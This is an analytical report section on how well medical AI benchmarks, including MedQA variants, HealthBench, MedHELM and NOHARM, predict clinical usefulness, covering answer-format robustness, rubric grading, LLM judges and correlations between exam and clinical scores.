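
The effect may also reflect habit more than reasoning. MedGemma, Google's small medical model, got 73.0% of MedQA questions right in free text but 4.7% when the correct option was missing and the right answer was "none". It must have been able to answer many of the questions and still chosen a wrong option. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach models to treat one of the options as correct. People who sit many exams may well learn the same habit, but neither study tested people on the altered questions.

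*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends on how the test presents "None of the above". The researchers took questions that the models had already answered correctly and removed the correct option. All eight models made substantial numbers of errors when "None of the above" was on the list. When the researchers left it off and told the models to reply that way if nothing fit, most models did so less than 40% of the time.

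This weakness could matter for real queries because doctors sometimes include options in their questions. The doctor who typed "k 2.9 on chlorthalidone stop or just replace" gave two options, but for some patients it is better to do both. A model that always picks from the options it is given could mislead this doctor, and the problem would not show up on ordinary MedQA questions because the correct answer is always listed.

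The altered questions also separate models that scored the same on the original ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 of Bedi's 68 original questions correctly, but answered 57 and 40 of the altered ones correctly, respectively. The rank correlation between scores on the two versions is about 0.81 across the six models. In ReMedQA it is about 0.85 across the ten models in the table, and would be higher without MedGemma. Scores on the original questions are still a fair guide to which models are weak, but are less useful for predicting which of two strong models will identify when every option is wrong.

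### Shuffled and relabeled options

Edits with no medical meaning should not affect a model that knows the answer. Wen and colleagues shuffled the options and, in another test, added wrong options from other MedQA questions until there were 26. Large models mostly kept the correct answer, though some without reasoning training became less accurate with 26 options. Small models changed their answers much more often, which the researchers attribute to memorized answers. A preference for certain positions in the list could have the same effect.

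Wen and colleagues started from questions that the models had answered correctly, so scores could only fall, and some drop would occur by chance even if the questions were repeated unchanged. They reduced this effect by asking each question five times and taking the majority answer. They also had no human comparison, though they expect people would cope well with most of the changes.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, when the images were removed. With the images, the same shuffle raised its score by 4.6 points, which Gu and colleagues say may be random variation. The drop could be partly random too, although the other models' scores without images also fell.

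Cocchieri and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven of their formats. On MedQA, GPT-5 mini scores 94.4% in the standard format but 65.9% on this strict measure. The strict score can't be higher than the model's score in its worst format, which was 72.4% with the correct option replaced. That change alone therefore accounts for at least 22 of the 28.5 points lost, and GPT-5 mini is much steadier under the other edits than the strict score suggests.

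One trivial edit did have a large effect. When Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the option letters A to D with Roman numerals, GPT-5 mini's score on MedMCQA fell from 82.5% to 67.8%. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, lost 7 and 9 points. None of the other seven models in the table lost more than about two points.

It's hard to see why numerals would make only OpenAI's models worse at medicine. More likely, there was a problem with how these models wrote their answers or how the program read them, as with Command R+ on the Vals AI leaderboard. But the change moved GPT-5 mini from first place to fourth, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, and a buyer who looked at only one version of the test couldn't know that the ranking depended on the format.

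### From vignettes to conversations

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT-MD, a method that turns a vignette, which gives the model all the facts at once, into a conversation in which the model has to gather them. Another AI system plays the patient. The woman with cramps, for example, might say only that her legs hurt at night, and the model would have to ask whether she had started any new drugs.

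The team tested four models, including GPT-4. All four did well on exam-style questions and worse in conversation, according to Harvard Medical School, where several of the researchers work. Conversation also lowered accuracy in the patient study by Raman and colleagues.

*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgical board questions and also found that diagnostic accuracy fell. Patients with impaired consciousness can't describe their own symptoms, so the researchers had to extend the method for them and gave the models structured access to objective clinical data.

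These changes show that it's hard to keep a case's content fixed when its format becomes a conversation. A real patient doesn't know her serum potassium, and a simulated one may leave out a detail that was in the vignette. The model then has less information, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean it reasons worse. A fair human comparison would have doctors question the same simulated patients, since many doctors would probably also do worse than on the written case.

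Unlike these patients, doctors who consult a chatbot know the case and can supply the facts in medical terms. They rarely need the model to take a full history, so the drop in CRAFT-MD probably overstates the problem for them. But they do leave facts out, so the model still has to ask for them. Of the experiments described here, CRAFT-MD comes closest to testing this skill. Researchers would need to run it on many more than four models to find out whether conversation changes the ranking.

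### Results on newer models

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so none of the results cover models released in 2026. Singh's team used GPT-4o and older models, and most of the models in the Glianorex study were released in 2024 or earlier.

Studies that repeated a test on later models, up to those from August 2025, had mixed results. The gap between closed and free-text answers was much smaller in ReMedQA than in FreeMedQA, though the grading had also changed. Accuracy did not decline when models saw only the answer options, with GPT-4o scoring 37% and GPT-5 mini 44% on slightly different sets of questions. GPT-5 mini still lost 22 points when the correct answer was replaced, compared with 37 for GPT-4o in Bedi's study and 9 for DeepSeek-R1.

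Retesting should take little work, since Cocchieri and colleagues have released their altered questions. In July 2026, Nature Health published a paper on DAS, a related system that automates red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model fail. Its code and datasets are also public, according to MCML (2026), a machine-learning research center in Munich.

Removing the options would probably make little difference for the newest models. All four models in OpenEvidence's comparison of September 2026 scored above 99% on MedQA. If such a model guesses as well from the options as GPT-5 mini, a score of 99% means it could answer about 98% of the questions without them. This reasoning doesn't apply to experiments that remove the correct answer or turn the question into a conversation. A model could answer every MedQA question correctly without options and still choose a wrong drug when the right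 one isn't listed, or fail to ask about the patient's kidneys.

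## Open-ended benchmarks graded with rubrics

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that score free-text answers against lists of criteria, most of them written by physicians. A model can ask for missing information, such as a patient's kidney function, and receive credit for asking. However, the questions aren't necessarily the ones clinicians ask, and the scores depend on what the rubric writers chose to reward.

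### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best known of these tests, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, and OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Medmarks* points out that most of the conversations are synthetic and that most of the users in them are patients or other members of the public.

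Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading that reply and assigned points to each one. A reply gains points for useful content and loses them for errors or dangerous advice.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, describe the scoring. An LLM judge, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the most points a reply could earn:

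score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose the woman's doctor sends the invented query "k 2.9 on chlorthalidone stop or just replace, ok to switch to losartan". Reply A recommends oral potassium and a switch to losartan, and adds that she needs no more blood tests. Reply B recommends the same treatment but also asks about her kidney function and suggests checking her magnesium. An invented rubric might score them like this:

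| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends oral potassium | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Supports replacing chlorthalidone with losartan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about kidney function or advises checking it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Advises checking at least one of: magnesium, heart rhythm, digoxin use | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Recommends another potassium test within a week | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that she needs no further blood tests | −7 | −7 | 0 |
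| Total | 30 possible | 4 | 25 |

Reply A scores 4 out of 30 points (13%), and Reply B scores 25 (83%). The last criterion describes a mistake, so a reply that meets it loses points. The maximum of 30 excludes this criterion. On the exam version of this question, both models would have chosen option C and received full marks.

HealthBench revealed differences between models that MedQA did not. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same MedQA score on the Vals AI leaderboard. On HealthBench, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 41.8% and GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, scored 67.2% with reasoning. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o1 scored 7.9% and GPT-5 scored 46.2%. GPT-4o scored 0.0% on this subset, probably because its penalties equaled or exceeded its points.

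This advantage didn't last long. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, ran eight recent models on HealthBench in fall 2026. Their scores had a standard deviation of no more than four points, so the project left HealthBench out of its index. It also dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models all scored at least 85.

### Checking the judge against physicians

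OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the data. 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether a reply met a given criterion. Most replies were each judged by two physicians.

The measure of agreement is macro F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

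where TP is the number of times the judge correctly gave that verdict, FP the number of times it gave the verdict wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given the verdict and didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the two values. The physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

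As a grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of criteria, but a consistent preference for long or confident replies, for example, can still bias the scores.

The check also covered only 34 criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. It is therefore weaker evidence on whether GPT-4.1 can judge a criterion about one drug dose in one patient.

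Newer benchmarks have checked their judges against physicians on a smaller scale. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared its judge with two physicians on 50 cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared its judge with three senior physicians on 159 replies. All the replies came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check could not show whether the judge favors some models over others. One of the two ways the judge could pass was to have a 95% confidence interval that included the physicians' average, which is easier with a small sample because the interval is wider.

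### MedHELM

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a list of the work that people in health care do. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed a draft with 98 tasks. The final list has 121 tasks in five categories: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration. The team, mostly at Stanford, then looked for a dataset to cover each of the 22 subcategories and made new ones where none existed.

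The resulting suite has 37 benchmarks. Of the 13 new ones, 12 come from electronic health records. But the suite also includes MedQA and MedMCQA, and only 13 of the 37 benchmarks require free-text answers. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark.

Anyone can download 16 of MedHELM's datasets, another seven require approval, and 14 are private. Researchers elsewhere can submit a model, and the MedHELM team will run it on the private data. Keeping the data private protects patients and keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders can't check the questions for faults the way the *Medmarks* physician checked MedQA's.

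*MedHELM* uses three language models to rate each answer in its 13 free-text benchmarks for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers compared this jury with clinicians on 56 answers from two of those benchmarks. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. An earlier version of the paper (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury, so the sample is too small to show that the jury is better than a clinician.

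The nine models in the published comparison scored 0.74 to 0.85 out of 1 for clinical notes and 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a jury can give partial credit for a decent note, while many of the other benchmarks require an exact match. The jury also scored clarity generously, with every judge averaging above 4.7 out of 5.

### Benchmarks based on clinicians' work

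OpenAI followed up in 2026 with HealthBench Professional. It covers care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI chose 525 of the 15,079 conversations that physicians in 50 countries had held with a chatbot. Physicians wrote 1,135 criteria for the chosen conversations, about two for each.

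These conversations are much closer than exam questions to what clinicians really ask, but they aren't a random sample of clinicians' questions. About a third come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

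Open-ended benchmarks have a more realistic mix of topics than closed ones. *InclusionMed* classified the tasks in five benchmarks, and its combined totals imply that a little under half of HealthBench Professional tasks concern treatment and roughly 13% concern diagnosis, compared with 33% and 14% of physicians' queries to OpenEvidence.

At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals. *InclusionMed* tested newer models in the fall of 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table shows its results for the top ten models in its overall index.

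| Model | Diagnosis and assessment | Treatment | Safety and ethics | Gathering information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 74.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.4 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 71.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 48.4 | 68.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 67.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 51.5 | 36.4 | 65.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57.6 | 52.2 | 49.1 | 59.9% |
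| Kimi K3 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 27.6 | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 57.3% |

(The first three columns are scores for groups of tasks, adjusted for the length of the reply. The last is the share of criteria about gathering information that the model passed, weighted by points and not adjusted for length.)

*InclusionMed* publishes the overall scores for this benchmark on its website. Its paper shows that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 in each of the five kinds of work, so the model's overall score must be higher than the 59.0 GPT-5.4 reached with the help of OpenAI's clinical product.

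All ten models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis, but they ranked in the same order on both, except that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7 swapped places. This suggests that a test with too many diagnosis questions, like MedQA, could still rank models correctly on treatment, though it may not show how far apart they are. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less than a point behind Grok 4.7 on diagnosis but 13 points behind on treatment, so a buyer who looked only at diagnosis would think the two were about equally good.

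Some of the low scores may reflect technical failures or a company's safety filter, because *InclusionMed* counted a request as a failed answer if it was still blocked after ten retries.

PhysicianBench has 100 cases in which a model works inside an electronic health record. The model has to find information in a patient's record, carry out actions such as placing an order, and document them. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and a model passes a case only if it meets every checkpoint in it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best in *InclusionMed*'s runs, with a pass rate of 62%. Across the ten models, the typical failure rate was 4.9% on checkpoints for finding data and 17.4% on checkpoints for carrying out actions, so reading the record was not the main difficulty.

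### Missing questions, omissions and overconfidence

On HealthBench Professional, "information gathering and clarification" was the weakest of eight kinds of criteria for seven of the ten models, with a median pass rate of 66%. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) had already described context-seeking on HealthBench as unreliable and noted that scores fell by a third in the worst case, a drop not visible in the average score.

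OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that newer models have improved. A panel of physicians compared replies from several models with replies that other physicians had written without AI. The panel found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than either older models or the physicians who wrote replies, and that it missed fewer warning signs. The announcement doesn't give the rates, and the conversations represent ChatGPT's users in general, not clinicians.

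Physicians also disagree about when a model should ask for more context. In the HealthBench data, they split on 30.0% of these cases, more than for any other group of criteria. A doctor in a hurry may prefer an answer with a stated assumption ("if her kidneys are normal") to a question. A low score on these criteria therefore partly reflects the rubric writer's preference.

Rubrics can also show what a reply leaves out. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, 1,496 of them written for health professionals. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria. The 11 models tested met only 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria.

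The models' low scores are partly due to how the cases were selected, since the researchers had removed those on which three earlier models scored above 50%. The researchers also asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and had other physicians grade the answers. On average, these answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria. GPT-5.1 graded the models, so the two sets of scores are only loosely comparable. Still, it's more likely that many of the criteria are things a busy doctor reasonably doesn't write down than that the physicians left out two-thirds of what mattered.

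Zheng and colleagues also report a stricter score, which gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria. If a reply meets s criteria, its score is

max(0, s − 9) / 21

The models scored 19 to 22 points lower on this strict measure, and the paper presents the difference as a persistent gap in coverage. Most of the difference comes from the strict measure's formula. A reply that meets 15 of the 30 criteria scores 50% on the ordinary measure but 6/21, or 28.6%, on the strict one.

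Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is harder to measure with a rubric, and MedHELM doesn't assess it systematically. The best recent evidence comes from clinicians who read the answers. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, nearly all with X-rays or other scans. A surgeon graded the 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 answers (21%) passed. The failing answers were fluent and showed no uncertainty.

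The clinicians chose cases they expected the models to fail, so the 21% figure isn't an estimate of everyday performance. The confident tone of the wrong answers is more worrying, because a doctor can't use tone to tell which answers to check.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the systems six of the cases in both multiple-choice and free-response form. The pass/fail verdict differed between formats in 16 of 42 comparisons. In 10 of these, the system passed only in free text, six of them on the same neck case. In the other 6, it passed only with options. Each system answered each case only once per format, so some verdicts might have changed even if the format had stayed the same.

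### What the rubric leaves out

*GAPS* (2025) objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand, without explaining why one criterion is worth more than another. In the invented rubric, a question about kidney function earns 8 points and a repeat blood test earns 5, but another doctor could easily swap the two scores.

Rubrics may also favor a style of answer that clinicians don't want. The MedHELM paper argues that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit a patient with nobody else to ask but may annoy a clinician who wants a brief answer. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length, which should help. Even so, physicians who wrote replies in their own specialty, with unlimited time and internet access, scored only 43.7 on it. We can't tell from this score whether the models really answer better than specialists or the rubrics reward things that specialists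 don't consider worth writing.

Dixit and Hosseini asked five language models to look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional. For 89% of the conversations, a majority of the models found that the rubric lacked a criterion for something the user had asked for. A majority also judged 56% of the criteria to be too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. These figures are uncertain because the five models rarely agreed on which criteria were faulty.

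Dixit and Hosseini's experiment with bundled criteria is more convincing. Reply B earned all 6 points for "at least one of: magnesium, heart rhythm, digoxin use" by mentioning only magnesium. Had the rubric listed these as three criteria worth 2 points each, Reply B would have earned only 2 points, and its score would have fallen from 83% to 70%. Dixit and Hosseini split the real bundles this way and regraded the same replies. Six models' average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, but their ranking did not change. The exact score therefore depends on how the rubric is worded, but the ranking seems more robust, at least to bundling.

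Some benchmark makers want to replace the physicians who write the criteria. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, so each point has a source, but this helps little with questions the guidelines don't cover. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a language model writes three to six criteria per question. When a claim is debatable, the model is instructed to check the reasoning, not the conclusion. This is sensible for questions with several acceptable answers, provided the model recognizes which claims are debatable.

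### Benchmarks made by model developers

OpenAI wrote both versions of HealthBench and uses its own models as the judges. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, produced ClinConsensus. A developer can gain an advantage on its own benchmark without cheating. If the same company's physicians help train the model and write the rubrics, the model will probably learn to write the kind of answer that the rubrics reward. OpenAI says it has turned its physicians' feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, and uses both versions of HealthBench to measure progress.

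In *InclusionMed*'s tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ranked first and second on HealthBench Professional for both diagnosis and treatment. On PhysicianBench, which OpenAI did not make, they ranked seventh and ninth among the same ten models. HealthBench Professional may favor OpenAI's models, or those models may be better at answering questions than at working in a patient's record. Determining which explanation is right would require grading the same answers with rubrics and judges from outside OpenAI.

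According to The Decoder, OpenAI replies that the benchmark and its data are open to anyone, and that OpenAI's models also rank at the top of MedHELM and Medmarks. The published results mostly support the claim about rankings. In MedHELM, OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first with DeepSeek R1, though GPT-4o came fifth. In Medmarks, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the first two places in the open-ended part, and GPT-5.1 came second to Gemini 3 Pro in the fixed-answer part. But Medmarks is not a fully independent check, because its open-ended part includes HealthBench itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is one of the judges for nearly all of that part.

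## Correlations between benchmark scores and clinical evaluations

Researchers can check directly whether a closed test works as a proxy by ranking the same models by exam score and by performance on clinical tasks, then measuring how closely the two rankings agree. Kim and Yoon (2025) did this in *Questioning Our Questions*, using 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies by other researchers. They found a rank correlation of 0.59 between MedQA scores and clinical performance.

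### How Kim and Yoon made the studies comparable

The search began with 19,322 papers from January 2023 to early January 2025. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small language model, helped screen abstracts and full texts. Included studies had to compare at least three models on at least 20 test items.

Some studies reported the percentage of correct answers, others clinicians' ratings, and others rates of bad answers. Kim and Yoon converted everything to a scale from 0 to 100 and reversed measures where lower is better. They kept one score per model for each task, preferably from the simplest prompting method. This left 195 tasks with an average of 3.6 models each.

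They then calculated a correlation within each task and averaged these correlations, giving somewhat more weight to larger evaluations. This is sensible because it compares models only on the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the result.

The exam scores came from papers, technical reports and developers' descriptions of their models. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so the researchers estimated them from each model's other scores. When they hid some known scores as a check, the estimates were off by 2.0 points on average. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 but not to rank two models a point apart.

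However, multiple-choice questions made up 66% of the evaluations classed as clinical, and board exams and quizzes supplied 39% of them. Much of the 0.59 correlation therefore reflects how well one exam predicts another.

### From a correlation to pairs of models

Someone choosing between two models needs to know how likely the one with the higher MedQA score is to do better on clinical tasks. If MedQA scores did not predict clinical performance, the probability would be 50%.

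A correlation can be turned into this probability if the two sets of scores have a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and a straight line with even scatter relates them. The 0.59 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks. The first step converts it to the ordinary correlation r between the underlying scores:

r = 2 sin(π × 0.59 / 6) ≈ 0.608

Now take two models at random. The difference between their exam scores and the difference between their clinical scores also have a correlation of r. The models keep their order if both differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

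P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 0.5 + 0.654/3.142 ≈ 0.71

So MedQA would put about 71% of pairs in the right order.

Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which counts pairs directly:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation for MedQA is 0.520, so 76% of pairs kept their order, since (1 + 0.520)/2 = 0.76. This calculation doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores.

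The two figures differ mainly because each task had so few models, and Spearman's correlation tends to be too low in small groups. If the underlying correlation were 0.73, tau would average 0.52 whatever the group size, while Spearman's correlation would average 0.57 with three models, 0.60 with four and 0.71 with very many. The 76% figure is therefore probably the better one, which means that MedQA orders about three in four pairs of models correctly.

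An evaluation with a few dozen questions will put some models in the wrong order by chance, so no test could agree with it on 100% of pairs. MedQA agrees with other medical benchmarks on about 83% of pairs of models, based on its average tau of 0.664, which makes 76% respectable by comparison.

### Where MedQA predicts well and badly

The next table breaks the MedQA result down. The last column is calculated from Kendall's tau.

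| Clinical evaluation | Tasks | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |
| *By source:* board exams | 19 | 0.76 | 86% |
| *By source:* clinical vignettes | 34 | 0.54 | 74% |
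| *By grading:* multiple choice | 69 | 0.60 | 77% |
| *By grading:* human ratings | 25 | 0.55 | 75% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to open-ended questions. MedQA predicted other multiple-choice results only two points better than it predicted experts' ratings, and the difference should have been much larger if MedQA mostly measured skill at multiple-choice tests. This suggests that test format matters less than critics often assume. It doesn't prove that MedQA predicts performance on doctors' queries, because some of the human ratings used fixed criteria and none of the tasks were random samples of those queries.

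The type of task seems to matter more. MedQA scores were only slightly better than chance at predicting performance on information extraction, which means finding specific facts in a text. Duke's record assistant mainly does similar work. Overall management, which includes a patient's care over time, was also among the areas that MedQA predicted less well.

The figure for treatment is encouraging because physicians ask OpenEvidence about treatment more than anything else, but it is an average over five tasks. With three models, tau for a single task can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, so one or two unusual studies could change the average a lot.

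Of the 15 benchmarks that Kim and Yoon compared, MedQA was the best predictor of clinical evaluations. Most of the medical subjects in MMLU had slightly lower correlations, from 0.54 to 0.56, and MedMCQA's was 0.54. PubMedQA's correlation was only 0.39, perhaps because it tests reading of abstracts, and MMLU anatomy had the lowest, at 0.30.

### Estimating one clinical score per model

Kim and Yoon also wanted to rank the models by clinical ability, which is difficult because few models had taken the same tasks. They used a Bayesian hierarchical model, a statistical method that estimates many related quantities together and pulls poorly measured ones toward the average. It treats each observed score as a sum:

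score = model's ability + effect of task type + effect of data source + effect of grading method + noise

For a model tested mostly on board exams, for instance, the method adjusts for how hard board exams are in general. It produced estimates for 59 models. Versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored highest, often above the average for doctors. Models with extra medical training did no better than general models of similar size.

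The ranking has some odd results, such as placing Claude 1.1, from early 2023, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024. This is probably because the formula has no term for the difficulty of each task, as there were too few models per task to estimate one. Researchers tend to give newer models harder questions, so a newer model can rank too low because its tasks were harder. Comparisons within tasks avoid this problem and are better evidence.

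### Closed and open-ended rankings in Medmarks

Kim and Yoon's data end before most reasoning models appeared. *Medmarks* includes newer models. It tested 61 models on 19 benchmarks with answers a program can check, mostly multiple-choice questions, and then tested 12 of those models on open-ended benchmarks graded by LLM judges.

A model's win rate is roughly the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over the benchmarks. The table shows ten models with published win rates on both parts, and their ranks among these ten.

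| Model | Fixed-answer win rate | Rank | Open-ended win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.663 | 1 | 0.471 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.640 | 2 | 0.624 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.626 | 3 | 0.500 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 4 | 0.639 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.620 | 5 | 0.452 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | 6 | 0.516 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.598 | 7 | 0.568 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.587 | 8 | 0.551 | 4 |
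| Qwen3 30B | 0.564 | 9 | 0.413 | 10 |
| Baichuan M2 | 0.558 | 10 | 0.476 | 7 |

Among the first eight models, only 12 of the 28 pairs (43%) are in the same order on both parts, and the rank correlation is about −0.14. Gemini 3 Pro drops from first place to seventh of the eight. Choosing among these models by their fixed-answer results would have been no better than choosing at random.

With only eight models, however, a true agreement of up to about 70% could produce a result this low by chance. The models' fixed-answer win rates are also within eight points of one another, so small changes in the tests could reorder them. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as a judge may also have influenced the result, since all three OpenAI models in the table moved up or kept their place.

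The two Baichuan models, which their Chinese developer trained specifically for medicine, show another way the rankings can reverse. Baichuan M3 started from Qwen3 235B and scores slightly below it on the fixed-answer part but five points above it on the open-ended part. Baichuan M2 scores just below Qwen3 30B on the fixed-answer part but six points above it on the open-ended part. As with Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, training seems to have improved the free-text answers without improving the exam score.

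### Exam scores and harmful advice

Doctors care at least as much about whether a model's advice could hurt a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 cases across 10 specialties, based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated the possible actions in each case, 4,249 in total, by how much good or harm each would do.

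The first version of the benchmark has three scores. Safety measures how much harm a model's advice avoids, with severe harm counting most. Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommends every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Restraint is the share of the model's non-harmful recommendations that are clearly appropriate rather than debatable. For the woman with low potassium, a model that recommended only oral potassium would score well on restraint and badly on completeness.

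Wu and colleagues compared these scores with five outside benchmarks. MedQA scores correlated significantly only with restraint (a Spearman correlation of 0.69, meaning that about 75% of pairs of models were in the same order on both measures). None of the five benchmarks predicted completeness. This is a serious gap because 76.6% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. The o3-mini model scored highest on restraint but lowest on completeness.

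Two non-medical benchmarks did predict safety. GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with safety, and LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, had a correlation of 0.63. The paper's abstract describes safety as moderately correlated with "existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks", but both figures it gives come from these general tests.

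MedQA scores may still be related to safety. The researchers set a stricter significance threshold because they made 15 comparisons, so with only 31 models, a real correlation of 0.4 could easily have missed it. The GPQA result is evidence against blaming the multiple-choice format, since GPQA is multiple choice too. Perhaps GPQA did better than MedQA because it was still hard enough to separate the models.

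### OpenEvidence and the harder questions

One press report describes a much larger gap for OpenEvidence. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, which summarizes an NBC News story, reports that the chatbot got a perfect score on the licensing exam but answered fewer than 45% of tougher medical questions correctly in an unpublished December study. The article doesn't state who conducted the study, where the questions came from, whether they had answer options, or who graded the answers. Readers can't check the figure without the study, so it is weak evidence.

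Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about open-ended questions, because a harder test lowers scores whatever its format. In *Medmarks*, the average score was 78.4% on MedQA and about 23.6% on MedXpertQA, which is also a closed test but a much harder one. That drop of about 55 points is as large as the one in the OpenEvidence story.

A comparison with other models on the same questions would be more useful. GPT-5 scored 97% on the licensing exam in OpenEvidence's own evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare. The exam would have ranked OpenEvidence and GPT-5 correctly if GPT-5 had scored 30% on the harder questions, but not if it had scored 60%. The Boing Boing article doesn't give GPT-5's score on those questions.

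There is somewhat better evidence that the system does worse on difficult cases. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 peer-reviewed studies, found that the system did best on structured questions covered by guidelines and that its accuracy varied in complex scenarios.

### General ability as a confounder

Some of the correlation between MedQA and clinical performance probably reflects general ability, not medical knowledge. In Kim and Yoon's data, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance as strongly as MedMCQA did (0.54). The correlation for HumanEval, a programming test, was 0.52.

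A partial correlation gives a rough idea of what MedQA adds. It estimates how strongly two measures would be related among models with the same score on a third. MedQA has a correlation of 0.59 with clinical performance, GSM8K has one of 0.54, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, so

(0.59 − 0.54 × 0.89) / √((1 − 0.54²)(1 − 0.89²)) ≈ 0.28

This estimate combines averages from small groups with a correlation across many models, so the exact number isn't reliable. It does suggest that MedQA measures something specific to medicine, but that general ability accounts for a good part of the 0.59. That part doesn't help in choosing between two models of similar general ability.

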